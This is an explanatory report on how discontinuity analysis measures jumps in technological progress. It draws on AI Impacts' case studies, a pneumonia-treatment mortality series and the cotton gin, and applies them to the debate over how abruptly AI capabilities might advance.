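# Choosing Metrics for Scientific Discoveries and Engineering Improvements in Discontinuity Analysis

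## What discontinuity analysis measures, and how discoveries differ from improvements

Discontinuity analysis is a method for checking whether a technology advanced much faster at one moment than expected from its earlier history. The analyst picks a quantity that people have increased over the years, such as the length of the longest bridge span or the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. The analyst then collects the records, works out how quickly they were improving, and measures how far a given record is above that trend, in years of progress. If a new bridge adds as much length to the record as the previous two centuries of bridge-building did, it represents about two hundred years of progress.

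Much of the method comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) had 21 case studies by its last substantial update in April 2020, ranging from Egyptian pyramids to chess programs. Its main authors were Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo.

### Why study pyramids and telegraphs

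Interest in the future of AI motivated this research. Some observers expected a massive jump in AI capability at some point, while others expected steady improvement, and the disagreement affected what anyone should do. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) gave a practical reason for tackling the question early. People who forecast AI by watching how fast machines replace workers, or how fast AI systems improve, are assuming that the important changes will come gradually. If the changes come abruptly, those indicators are much less informative.

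AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points to the scenario in which one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as a person in every area.) That scenario arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere, so how much effort it warrants depends on how likely such a discontinuity is.

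The project set out to learn from the history of other technologies how common large jumps are and whether anything predicts where they occur. The frequency would serve as a starting estimate for AI, which evidence about AI itself could then raise or lower.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts explains the calculation with made-up numbers. Suppose the last record, five years ago, stood at 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development now reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, which at 2 units a year amounts to 100 years of progress. Five years really did go by, though, and the old trend would have delivered some progress in that time anyway, so AI Impacts subtracts them. The result is a 95-year discontinuity. In general:

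jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier rate per year − years since the last value

The same figure also measures how early the advance came. On the old trend, progress would have reached the 800-unit mark 100 years after the last record. It reached that mark after 5 years, which was 95 years early.

Because of this subtraction, a jump can have a size of zero even when a lot of progress arrives at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a century with no progress, followed by the whole century's expected progress in one go. Anyone living at the time would presumably find the jump sudden, but the formula counts only progress beyond what was expected by that date.

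The earlier rate matters just as much, because the size of the jump is divided by it. If the metric in the example had been growing by 20 units a year, the same jump from 600 to 800 would be worth 10 years of progress. Subtracting the 5 years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 5 years, which would be unremarkable. A very large discontinuity can therefore come from a remarkable invention or from a field that had been progressing very slowly, and telling which usually requires looking at the underlying data.

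Where a quantity grows by a roughly constant percentage, the analyst counts doublings instead of units. Grace's original example was explosives. Their power per unit of weight had doubled fewer than two times in 1,100 years, and then the first nuclear weapons added more than eleven doublings at once. At the old pace, eleven doublings take around six thousand years. (AI Impacts later put the figure at about seven thousand.)

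AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *substantial* if it is worth at least 10 years of earlier progress, and *large* if it is worth at least 100. The label *robust* depends on judgement instead of a threshold. If the earlier records are sparse or scattered, several trends fit them about equally well, and a new point that misses the best-fitting one is not very surprising. So a researcher looked at each discontinuity and labelled it robust only if they judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend. Grace judged the argon flash, a very bright light source from 1943 that works by setting off explosives in argon gas, not robust, even though it was about 1,000 years ahead of trend.

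### What the project found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty of them contained at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 contained a large one. Across all the trends, 63 events produced 88 substantial discontinuities. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

The number of events means more than the number of discontinuities, as Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, pointed out, since one event can cause a jump in as many similar metrics as anyone cares to define. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, for instance, shows up in the speed of passengers and again in the speed of military payloads. These are the ten events, each with one metric on which it jumped:

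| Event | Metric | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
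| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
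| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

AI Impacts found a large robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), but this share does not give the odds that an ordinary technology will jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. From these they favoured cases that looked likely to be discontinuous and had data that was easy to find. AI Impacts treats its figures as at best a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even that bound may be too low, since the researchers covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the periods they left out.

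A less selective sample gives lower numbers, as one would expect. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 50 technologies picked roughly at random and puts the share with a "big" discontinuity between 8% and 24%. This is only a rough check, because the two projects may not mean the same thing by a big jump.

Grace expected that further work might change one or two entries in the list of ten, and would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

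### Improvements and discoveries

The table puts very different achievements side by side. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, and apparently nobody built a larger one for about forty years. It did what other ships did, but on a scale for which there turned out to be little demand. Its owners never filled the cargo holds, and they ran it at a loss for years before selling it to lay telegraph cable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* attributes the jump to a mixture of technological innovation and poor financial decisions.

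This is an engineering improvement, meaning a better result on a metric that existing methods were already improving. The George Washington Bridge is another. Its designer relied on a new and unconfirmed theory of how stiff a long deck needs to be, but the bridge still counts as an improvement because builders had been lengthening bridge spans for a long time.

In this report, a discovery makes it possible to do something that nobody could do before. Examples include penicillin, the first true antibiotic, and the laser. Earlier artificial lights mostly became more intense by getting hotter. A laser uses energy stored in a material to amplify light in a highly ordered way, which removes the limit that heat imposes.

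Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, makes a similar distinction. He reserves the term "major technological advancement" for important new capabilities and clear turning points in how civilization solves problems, such as flight, the telegraph, nuclear weapons, the transistor, the laser and penicillin. Many of the record ships and buildings do not qualify, because they used existing methods and materials and were built when somebody had the money and the desire to build something very big. His distinction differs slightly from the one between discovery and improvement, since he also excludes new capabilities that have so far been useful only to scientists, such as detecting gravitational waves.

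The evidence doesn't show that discoveries cause large discontinuities and improvements cause small ones. An oversized ship produced a discontinuity of about 400 years, while the laser produced no substantial discontinuity in light intensity, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity*. The argon flash had sharply raised the record 17 years earlier, and the laser roughly matched the faster trend that resulted.

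Korzekwa suggests a more general reason, which is that first versions are usually terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. A new kind of device may therefore start near or below the existing record on an established metric, and surpass it only after people have had time to improve the device. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception he knows of, because wartime pressure forced the designers to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. These are impressions drawn from cases that people had nominated as possible discontinuities, and Korzekwa gives about even odds that at least one of his claimed patterns is mostly wrong.

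### One advance can be both

Penicillin shows how hard it can be to say when a discovery happened, and which part of it an analyst is measuring. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould on one of his laboratory dishes was killing the bacteria around it. He could not purify the substance responsible, and nobody made progress in isolating it as a medicine for a decade (Gaynes, 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*). A team at Oxford University eventually isolated it, and in February 1941 they treated their first patient, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved dramatically within a day or so, but died after the supply ran out.

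The remaining problem was largely one of production, and the solution came mostly from the United States. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes the steps. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, raised the yield tenfold. Its staff found a strain of the mould that would grow submerged in a tank instead of only on the surface of a liquid, and later a much more productive strain on a cantaloupe from a local market. Drug companies learned to aerate, cool and stir very large vats. Production moved from one-litre flasks with a yield below 1% to 10,000-gallon tanks with a yield of 80 to 90%.

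AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) dates American mass production of penicillin to between 1942 and 1944. US output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, almost eighty times as much.

Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but most of the engineering was done in the early 1940s. An analyst won't find a jump in public health around 1928, because there was no drug to give anyone. A jump in penicillin output in 1944 reflects the use of corn-steep liquor and stirring equipment at least as much as Fleming's discovery.

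### Where discoveries cause trouble

The formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, and a discovery may not have one. Before anyone made penicillin, annual production was zero and was not growing. Dividing by that zero rate makes the first usable batch equal to infinitely many years of progress. The same is true of the first unit of anything, so the result does not measure how much penicillin mattered. AI Impacts treats increases from zero separately, and it does not normally measure a jump at a point with fewer than two earlier data points.

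Some discoveries can be compared with earlier technologies. Nuclear weapons relied on a new source of energy, but analysts can compare them with a thousand years of figures for chemical explosives. Even penicillin had forerunners in Salvarsan, an arsenic compound used against syphilis from 1910, and the sulfa drugs, which reached the market in the 1930s. An analyst who tracks drugs that kill bacteria in patients can add penicillin to the record of these earlier drugs, while one who tracks only antibiotics has to start a new record.

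The other problem is that one advance affects many quantities, and it can be a large jump in some but not in others. The first transatlantic telegraph was 2,085 years ahead of trend for a message of 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace estimates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, listed several ways in which penicillin might have been a discontinuity. It could have been far more effective than earlier drugs or much cheaper than expected, or it could have caused a sudden rise in life expectancy or a sudden fall in disease.

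The two problems are connected. An analyst who has no earlier trend for the new drug can get one by switching to a broader metric, such as deaths from a disease that older drugs also treated, but there are usually several to choose from. For syphilis, AI Impacts considered the number of cases, the number of deaths, the effectiveness of treatment and its full cost to the patient. It had yearly figures for only the first two.

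## Check whether an earlier trend exists

Before measuring how far a new drug or machine is above trend, an analyst has to check whether there was a trend. AI Impacts uses the Xootr, a brand of kick scooter, as an example with no earlier trend. On the first day of production, the number of Xootrs in the world presumably went from zero to one. That number had never grown before, so comparing the increase with its past growth rate would mean dividing by zero. The same is true of the first batch of penicillin.

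Strictly speaking, that division is undefined rather than infinite. An analyst could assume a tiny earlier rate instead. At a tenth of a scooter per year, the first Xootr is worth 10 years of progress, and at a thousandth it is worth 1,000. Nothing in the data supports one rate over the other, so the size of the jump depends entirely on the analyst's assumption.

Every metric that starts at zero and later changes has one such step, when it first moves away from zero. AI Impacts treats these steps separately from discontinuities, because otherwise the introduction of each new scooter brand would count as a discontinuity.

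AI Impacts requires two earlier data points because a rate of progress can't be calculated from one. It also doesn't score a point when it suspects that earlier records are missing or when the point's value is too ambiguous, though it may still use that point to establish the trend for later ones.

A related record can sometimes stand in for a missing one. When AI Impacts assessed the *Great Eastern*, it had no long series for the world's largest ships, but it had one for the Royal Navy's, and it knew that a recent navy ship had been the largest in the world. The world record can never be below the navy's, so if the two were equal just before the *Great Eastern*, the world record must have started level with the navy's or above it and cannot have risen faster. The *Great Eastern* was a discontinuity even compared with the navy's rate of growth.

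### The "starting high" argument

Excluding these steps might mean ignoring something important. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it also raised the most joy anyone had ever got from a roller coaster, which is a slightly more interesting metric. The first aeroplane did not go very far, fast or high, but it was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build much narrower ones first. Few people care how wide an aeroplane is. But if an unimportant characteristic can start at a high value, perhaps an important one can too.

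AI Impacts calls this "starting high", where "high" refers to the effect on society, since a jump can't be measured in years of earlier progress if there was none. The argument came up in the debate about AGI for several reasons. AGI would be especially novel, so it might open up metrics with no earlier progress. A fully developed version would be far beyond present abilities, so even the most basic working version might have a large impact. Some people also think AGI is unlikely to come in versions that work, but badly, although AI Impacts says it doesn't understand the basis for this well enough to explain it.

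AI Impacts replies that an important metric is very unlikely to start this way. If an ability matters, people probably already wanted its results and had another way of getting them. There should be a broader metric with a history, and the new technology should produce a jump in it. For example, it is hard to imagine an AI system acquiring a trait that revolutionized the economy without a sudden change in how well people can turn resources into profit, which they have long measured. If no broader metric jumps, AI Impacts does not consider the new ability interesting.

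It also knew of no general tendency for technologies that become very important to begin with larger jumps, though it had not looked for one. Among the discontinuities it had documented by then, nuclear weapons were arguably very important, while high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes were not.

### When the reply fails

The reply assumes that somebody was pursuing the broader purpose and recording the results. AI Impacts concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad metrics. If nobody recorded how well people were achieving a purpose, the analyst has no earlier trend to extrapolate, even if the purpose was real and important.

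We can learn little about technology from a jump if nobody was pursuing the purpose beforehand. AI Impacts gives the example of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, whose number might rise sharply without any new invention if one rich person took an interest.

The reply also works only if older methods achieved something. If they all scored close to zero on the broader metric, switching to it brings back the original problem or, at best, replaces an undefined jump with an enormous one whose size depends on very small differences between early failures.

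Broadening a metric tends to shrink the jump. AI Impacts expects the distance people can travel per dollar to be more discontinuous for Xootrs than for scooters in general, and more discontinuous for scooters than for all means of transport. Someone who wanted to show that progress was smooth could keep broadening the metric until the jump disappeared. The sensible place to stop is the purpose people used the thing for, which for a scooter is probably getting across town.

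Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, classed several of the big discontinuities in the survey of 50 technologies as zero-to-one steps, including aviation, spaceflight and nuclear weapons. He expects AI to show such steps too, such as language models learning arithmetic quite abruptly. But he considers most such steps nearly irrelevant to whether AI will leap suddenly at around human level. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had little effect on things people cared about, and he believes few people had been working on flight. He suspects that almost nobody had been trying to do what PCR, a technique for copying DNA, made possible.

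Shah's exception is nuclear weapons, which took a huge effort and had a huge effect on things people cared about. He was working largely from memory and warned that he knew very little about most of these fields, so his classification of any one case carries less weight than his reason for discounting them. His reason is that when many people are already working hard to improve something, they have probably found the easy gains, which leaves less room for a sudden one.

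### Which antibacterial drug came first?

Whether an earlier trend exists can depend on how the metric is defined, as antibacterial drugs show. Salvarsan, a synthetic compound from 1910, killed syphilis bacteria inside the patient's body but did little against most other bacterial infections. Prontosil, the first sulfa drug, was a red dye that Gerhard Domagk tested in Germany in the early 1930s. It worked against some common bacterial infections.

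An analyst looking for the first synthetic drug to treat a bacterial infection throughout the body will choose Salvarsan, while one looking for the first with broader uses will choose Prontosil. If the definition requires the drug to *kill* bacteria, it arguably excludes Prontosil, because sulfa drugs mainly stop bacteria multiplying and leave the immune system to clear the infection. Penicillin does kill bacteria, but it doesn't count as synthetic because a mould makes it.

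Each of these definitions describes a kind of drug, and the first drug of any kind has no predecessors. If the definition is "synthetic drug that kills bacteria in the body", there is no trend before Salvarsan. Slightly different wording would make Prontosil or penicillin the first of its kind instead. The analyst can therefore turn any of the three into a step from zero without learning how well it worked.

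Defining the metric by purpose avoids this. People had always tried to survive bacterial pneumonia, and doctors were counting deaths from it well before any of these drugs existed. *Cures for Pneumonia* (1905) repeats a report that 533 of 991 pneumonia patients in Philadelphia hospitals (54%) had died. It also lists treatments that doctors recommended, including bleeding, sweating and large doses of calomel, a mercury compound.

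These treatments do not seem to have produced much progress. Tartaro (1906), in *A Report of 25 Cases of Pneumonia Treated with Pane's Antipneumonic Serum*, complained that the percentage of deaths was as high as it had been fifty years before. He was promoting a new serum, which gave him a reason to be pessimistic about the old remedies. Still, the 1905 note also reports a claim, based on admittedly imperfect statistics, that pneumonia had been less deadly when doctors treated it by bleeding.

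A metric can therefore have a long history but no usable rate of progress. If deaths were flat for fifty years, the earlier rate was zero, so the first treatment to reduce them presents the same problem as the first Xootr.

### Deaths from pneumonia, treatment by treatment

That first treatment was antiserum. Doctors exposed an animal to the pneumococcus, the bacterium that caused most of the pneumonia they treated, and then gave patients antibodies in serum from the animal's blood. According to *Biological puzzles solved by using Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a 2024 review, doctors were using antiserum by 1913, and it reduced the death rate from 25.0% to 7.5%. Sulfapyridine, a later sulfa drug, came into general use in the winter of 1938–39, and penicillin followed in the 1940s.

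Good figures for these treatments are available partly because drug regulators still need them. A company with a new pneumonia drug usually tests it against an existing one to show that it is not unacceptably worse. That test is informative only if the existing drug is known to be much better than no treatment. Doctors stopped leaving patients untreated long ago, so regulators have gone back to studies from the 1920s to the 1960s.

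Singer collected the main ones for the US Food and Drug Administration in *Treatment Effect of Antibacterial Drugs in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*. The table gives the percentage of patients who died, with the number of patients in brackets where Singer reports it. "No specific treatment" means ordinary nursing and supportive care.

| Study | How the groups were formed | No specific treatment | Antiserum | Sulfa drug | Penicillin and similar antibiotics |
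|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlem Hospital, 1927–28, one type of pneumococcus | Alternate patients | 34% (109) | 20% (114) | | |
| Birmingham, England, 1938 | Alternate patients | 27% (100) | | 8% (100) | |
| Graham and colleagues, 1939 | Alternate patients | 23% (30) | | 6% (50) | |
| Johannesburg, 1939, two groups | Treated patients and untreated controls | 19% and 22% | | 9% and 7% | |
| Boston City Hospital, 1929–41 | Earlier patients as controls | 41% (2,832) | | 17% (1,220) | |
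| Dowling and Lepper, 1951 | Earlier patients as controls | 31% (1,087) | below untreated (889) | 13% (1,274) | 5% (920) |
| Austrian and Gold, 1964, bacteria in the blood | Earlier patients as controls | about 80% (384) | 47% (93) | | about 15% (298) |

Dowling and Lepper's comparison comes closest to a complete series. The death rate fell from 31% without treatment to 13% with sulfa drugs and 5% with antibiotics. Antiserum comes between no treatment and sulfa drugs, and it helped younger patients more than older ones.

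The order of the treatments is clearer than the size of the differences between them. In the studies that were not restricted to patients with bacteria in their blood, the death rate without specific treatment ranges from 19% to 41%. That spread of 22 percentage points is larger than the benefit of sulfa drugs in most of the studies. An analyst who compared the untreated death rate from Johannesburg with the sulfa death rate from Boston would conclude that the drug barely reduced deaths.

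Penicillin is a worse example. In a small Boston study from 1944, 7 of the 37 patients who received only penicillin died (19%), compared with 8% of those on sulfapyridine in the earlier Birmingham trial. More than half of the penicillin patients were severely ill when they arrived, and some were in shock, so it is misleading to put these results in sequence and treat penicillin as a step backwards.

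Fleming and Powers (2008), in *Issues in Noninferiority Trials*, also describe an old study in which 9 of 18 patients who received sulfanilamide, an early sulfa drug, died, compared with 1 of 18 who received no specific treatment. All of the untreated patients were under 30 and had no bacteria in their blood. In the treated group, 13 were over 30 and 10 had bacteria in their blood. The study's author concluded that sulfanilamide was not very useful on its own, but the groups differed too much for these figures to show that.

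Fleming and Powers found no trial that had randomly assigned patients to an antibacterial drug or to supportive care alone. The best available design was alternation, in which every other patient got the treatment. Doctors using this design knew what the next patient would receive, which could influence whom they enrolled. Two known flaws in the Birmingham trial probably bias its results in opposite directions. The doctors gave some early patients doses that they later considered too low, which would hide some of the benefit. They also left out anyone who died within 24 hours, which Fleming and Powers expect to exaggerate the benefit.

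To make the groups more comparable, Fleming and Powers combined ten papers that reported patients' ages and whether they had bacteria in their blood. Among patients aged 12 to 29 without bacteria in their blood, 9% of those left untreated died, compared with 4% of those given antibacterial drugs. Among patients aged 50 or over with bacteria in their blood, the figures were 93% and 48%. So we need to state the metric's population as well as its purpose. If a hospital began admitting milder cases, its death rate would fall without any new treatment.

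Choosing too narrow a population can also bring the zero back. The Harlem trial sorted its patients by their condition on arrival. Of those in poor condition, every one who received standard care died, compared with 64% of those who received antiserum. Survival in this group therefore went from zero to 36%, and there is no earlier rate to divide by. For the whole group, survival went from 66% to 80%. (The trial did not report how many patients were in poor condition, so the 36% may come from very few people.)

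Whether antiserum belongs in the series depends on the analyst's question. Fleming and Powers did not use it to estimate the benefit of modern drugs, because it strengthens the immune response, while the drugs act on the bacteria. That makes sense for their question, but if an analyst is asking whether sulfapyridine suddenly improved survival, leaving out antiserum would remove the existing treatment to compare it with.

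Doctors at the time saw antiserum and sulfa drugs as competitors. In *Chemotherapy versus Combined Chemotherapy and Serum in the Treatment of Pneumonia*, Plummer, Liebmann and colleagues (1941) alternately assigned 607 patients at Bellevue Hospital in New York to a sulfa drug alone or the drug with antiserum, to see whether adding serum would reduce deaths further. Fleming and Powers cite the trial as evidence that the serum brought no clear extra benefit. In this case, at least, the assumption behind AI Impacts' reply holds, since people were pursuing the broader purpose, and measuring it, both before and after the new drugs arrived.

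The series is hard to extend to the present. FDA's *Community-Acquired Bacterial Pneumonia* (2020) still relies on the three comparisons with earlier patients as support for an effect on deaths, but notes that fewer than 20% of the patients in recent trials had a documented pneumococcal infection. If those trials were added, the table would compare different diseases as well as different treatments.

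### First versions are usually poor

Korzekwa's impression is that the first versions of new technologies are almost always terrible, which suggests that analysts can worry less about steps from zero. Besides the slow steamship and the dim laser, he points to the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which was often out of action and lasted only three weeks. The first aeroplane to fly the Atlantic took about the shortest practical route and crashed on landing in Ireland.

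His explanation is that getting something to work at all is easier if you ignore most of what would make it useful. The builders of a First World War bomber had to improve its range to get it across the ocean, but they could give up its ability to carry bombs. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while his competitors were working on designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right.

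Korzekwa's exception to the pattern is the first nuclear weapon, whose designers had to work quickly, in secret, and with very little material to spare. He thinks that without those constraints they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. Similarly, he expects new AI capabilities to appear first in poor systems most of the time, but thinks a state spending many billions might produce a first version that is already dangerous.

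Korzekwa has not tested the pattern statistically, and his selection strongly favoured advances with clear metrics of progress. His sample is therefore most likely to be missing technologies that made it possible to do something nobody had measured before, and AI Impacts' reply is weakest for those technologies.

His cases also show why it helps to search carefully for predecessors. He was often surprised to find that progress just before a famous invention had been fast enough to shrink the apparent jump, or even remove it. For example, penicillin arrived during a period of major improvements in treating bacterial infections, and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in US syphilis deaths when the drug came into use.

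### A test to apply before calculating

An analyst can check for an earlier trend in three steps:

1. **Name the purpose** in words that would have made sense before the invention. A doctor in 1905 would have understood "surviving bacterial pneumonia", but not "recovering on an antibiotic".
2. **List what served that purpose before**, including methods that work in a completely different way, and including doing nothing. Date each one by when people could first use it. Dowling and Lepper published in 1951, but their untreated patients belong at the beginning of the series.
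3. **Look for at least two earlier values** in the same unit and for similar patients or users, and check that there was some progress between them. Two identical values satisfy the rule about data points but still give a rate of zero.

For pneumonia, antiserum fails the last step of this check because the earlier values show no clear improvement. Sulfapyridine passes because ordinary care and antiserum provide two different earlier levels, and penicillin passes with three. When a technology fails the check, the analyst can still report when the jump happened and what the new value was, but should not say how many years of earlier progress the jump equals.

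## Choose the metric before computing the result

Once an analyst knows that a technology has a usable history, they must decide what to measure. The choice can be wide, as with Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793. A gin separates cotton fibre from the seeds, and people commonly credit Whitney's version with making cotton so profitable that it revived the demand for slave labour in the American South. AI Impacts lists eight metrics that one might expect a new gin to change. The first column gives that list, slightly reworded.

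| Metric | What an analyst learns from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton a gin can process per minute in perfect laboratory conditions | How fast the machine can run | Breakdowns and ordinary workers |
| Cotton that users gin per day | How much the machine gets done in practice | How many people it takes |
| Cotton that users gin per worker per day | How much labour the machine saves | The price of the machine, and any animals that drive it |
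| The same, adjusted for the quality of the cotton and of the workers | Whether the saving is real if the fibre is worse or the workers are more skilled | The price of the machine |
| Cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton | Whether the gin is worth using | Harm to workers, unless somebody puts a price on it |
| Number of injuries from ginning | How dangerous the work is | How much cotton people got in return |
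| Number of gins in use | How widely people adopted them | Whether the gin was good or cotton was just selling well |
| Value of cotton | What happened in the cotton market | Which of many causes moved the price |

Even these descriptions are not fully specific. AI Impacts points out that an analyst also has to say where the numbers come from, for example any claim found within a day of searching online.

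AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in cotton ginned per worker per day. The earliest believable figures are for an improved version from two years later, which was 23 years ahead. The original was somewhat less productive but two years earlier, so it was at most 25 years ahead. If it accounted for half of the gain, it was 13 years ahead.

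AI Impacts would have preferred to measure the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, because that is closer to what gin users wanted to improve, but it had no clear data. The indirect evidence is mixed. Whitney's gin damaged the fibre, and textile makers complained. But it could handle short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow but had been very hard to clean. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, yet some growers kept using foot-powered gins for at least sixty years. US cotton production grew about as fast before 1793 as after. AI Impacts tentatively doubts that the gin was a large discontinuity in cost, though it may have been a moderate one.

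An analyst who had counted Whitney-type gins instead would have found a step from zero followed by very rapid growth, even though the machine was the same.

### Which types of metric jumped

AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends in two ways. One classification is by subject:

- *Technical* metrics are basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of a light or the energy of a particle in an accelerator.
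- *Product* metrics describe things people use, such as the size of the largest ship or the cotton ginned per person per day.
- *Industry* metrics cover a whole industry, such as the total number of books produced.
- *Societal* metrics cover society at large, such as deaths from syphilis.

The other classification is by how closely the metric tracks the purpose of the activity. A *feature* is a good characteristic that falls well short of the whole purpose. Ship size is a feature, because shipowners mostly want to carry cargo and passengers at a profit. A *performance proxy*, such as cotton ginned per person per day, roughly tracks the purpose. A *value proxy*, such as the real price of books or explosive power per dollar, roughly tracks the activity's value after accounting for costs.

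Most of the trends were in three combinations of these types:

| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity of 10 years or more | Number of such discontinuities | Average per trend | Large discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

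Technical metrics are the closest of these to scientific results, but they jumped less often than product features. Someone who expected science to advance in leaps and engineering in small steps might have predicted the opposite.

The sample is too small and too uneven to settle the matter, though. The figure of 4.6 depends heavily on a few subjects that AI Impacts measured several times. Four overlapping trends in the height of structures had between five and eight discontinuities each, and two trends in the size of Royal Navy ships had 17 between them. Those six trends account for at least half of the 73. (The navy's 17 also disappear if one fits a different curve.)

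Counting trends instead of discontinuities reduces this problem and narrows the gap: 13 of the 16 product trends jumped, compared with 4 of the 8 technical ones. If the "product" and "technical" labels were assigned at random among these 24 trends, 4 or fewer of the technical trends would have jumped about 13% of the time. The technical group also contains repeats. It presumably includes three measures of particle accelerators, none of which jumped, and counting them as one would change the technical figure to 4 of 6.

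The type of metric is also weak evidence of what caused a jump. A discovery in physics can show up in a product people use, and a technical record can rise because someone bought a bigger machine. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, a difference between two groups may only reflect which kinds of jump people remembered to suggest.

The contrast between features and performance proxies looks stronger, but I would treat it as suggestive. Eleven of the 16 product features had a large discontinuity, and none of the six performance proxies did. If the labels were assigned at random, a split that extreme would occur only about 0.6% of the time. But cotton ginning is one of the performance proxies, and two earlier gins, from 1747 and 1788, look more than a thousand years ahead of trend. AI Impacts evidently left them out of the count, which is reasonable, since it suspects it is missing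 data from those years. If those discontinuities were real, the 0.6% would become about 4%. Another performance proxy, the effectiveness of syphilis treatment, received only a brief investigation.

### The argument from effort

Shah's point that hard work uses up the easy gains is a reason to expect such a contrast. When many people are trying to improve a metric, only small gains are left, so it should rise fairly smoothly. A characteristic that nobody is working on can stay far below what is possible, and then jump when somebody takes an interest or changes it by accident. The builders of the Paris Gun wanted to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, and the altitude record was a by-product.

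Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects AI to advance fairly gradually, made this argument in a 2018 essay. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt change, pointed to human evolution, since chimpanzees and humans are closely related but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, so technological ability could increase suddenly. He expects the usefulness of AI to improve more steadily because the people who build it will be aiming at usefulness.

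Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a company with no sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump can only happen at a company that has neglected something obvious for years, and most companies care too much about profit to do that.

Katja Grace gave a second argument for the same conclusion, based on cost, in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015). If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, then a project that is a superb bargain this year was probably a good bargain last year, and somebody would have done it then. New technologies might still be suddenly very good, but they would also be expensive, and nothing would suddenly be a superb bargain.

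Both versions assume there are plenty of small improvements to find. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano's essay, objects that this depends on how the possible designs are laid out and how people search through them. A search moves in small steps when good designs lie close together, but when the next good design is far away, people can make little progress for years despite hard work and then leap. Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence that such leaps exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, because a fairly small change to an ape's brain gave it abilities in a huge range of new areas.

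People may also fail to try things. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, another discussion of Christiano's essay, raises the question of whether developers will pursue every simple and powerful change. History gives some reason to doubt that they will. Medicine had few motives as strong as curing infections, yet nobody isolated penicillin as a drug for a decade after its discovery.

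Effort on one method doesn't use up the easy gains in another. Shipping companies competed for decades over the fastest Atlantic crossing, so people certainly cared about this metric. Yet the first non-stop flight put the speed of a military payload across the Atlantic 351 years ahead of trend. Aeroplanes couldn't affect the metric until they could fly well over a thousand miles without landing. By 1919 they had been getting faster for sixteen years, and all of that progress showed up in the Atlantic record at once.

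### When effort hides a discovery

Effort can also make a record look smoother than the technology behind it. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs. The best score had improved quite smoothly for about seven years, although he could list only around ten important advances.

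Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a neural network while it trains. Greenblatt considers it a relatively large advance and says that removing it from current models would do them great harm. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate, measured by how often the right label was not among the program's top five guesses, only from 4.94% to 4.82%. He attributes the small gain to the researchers tuning their system only until it beat the record, which was what they needed for the paper. He grants that this should matter less when beating the record by a wide margin is easy, as it seems to have been for a later design called the residual network.

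Greenblatt concludes that smooth progress on benchmarks is weak evidence about a future in which the incentives are different. The replies to his post pull in several directions:

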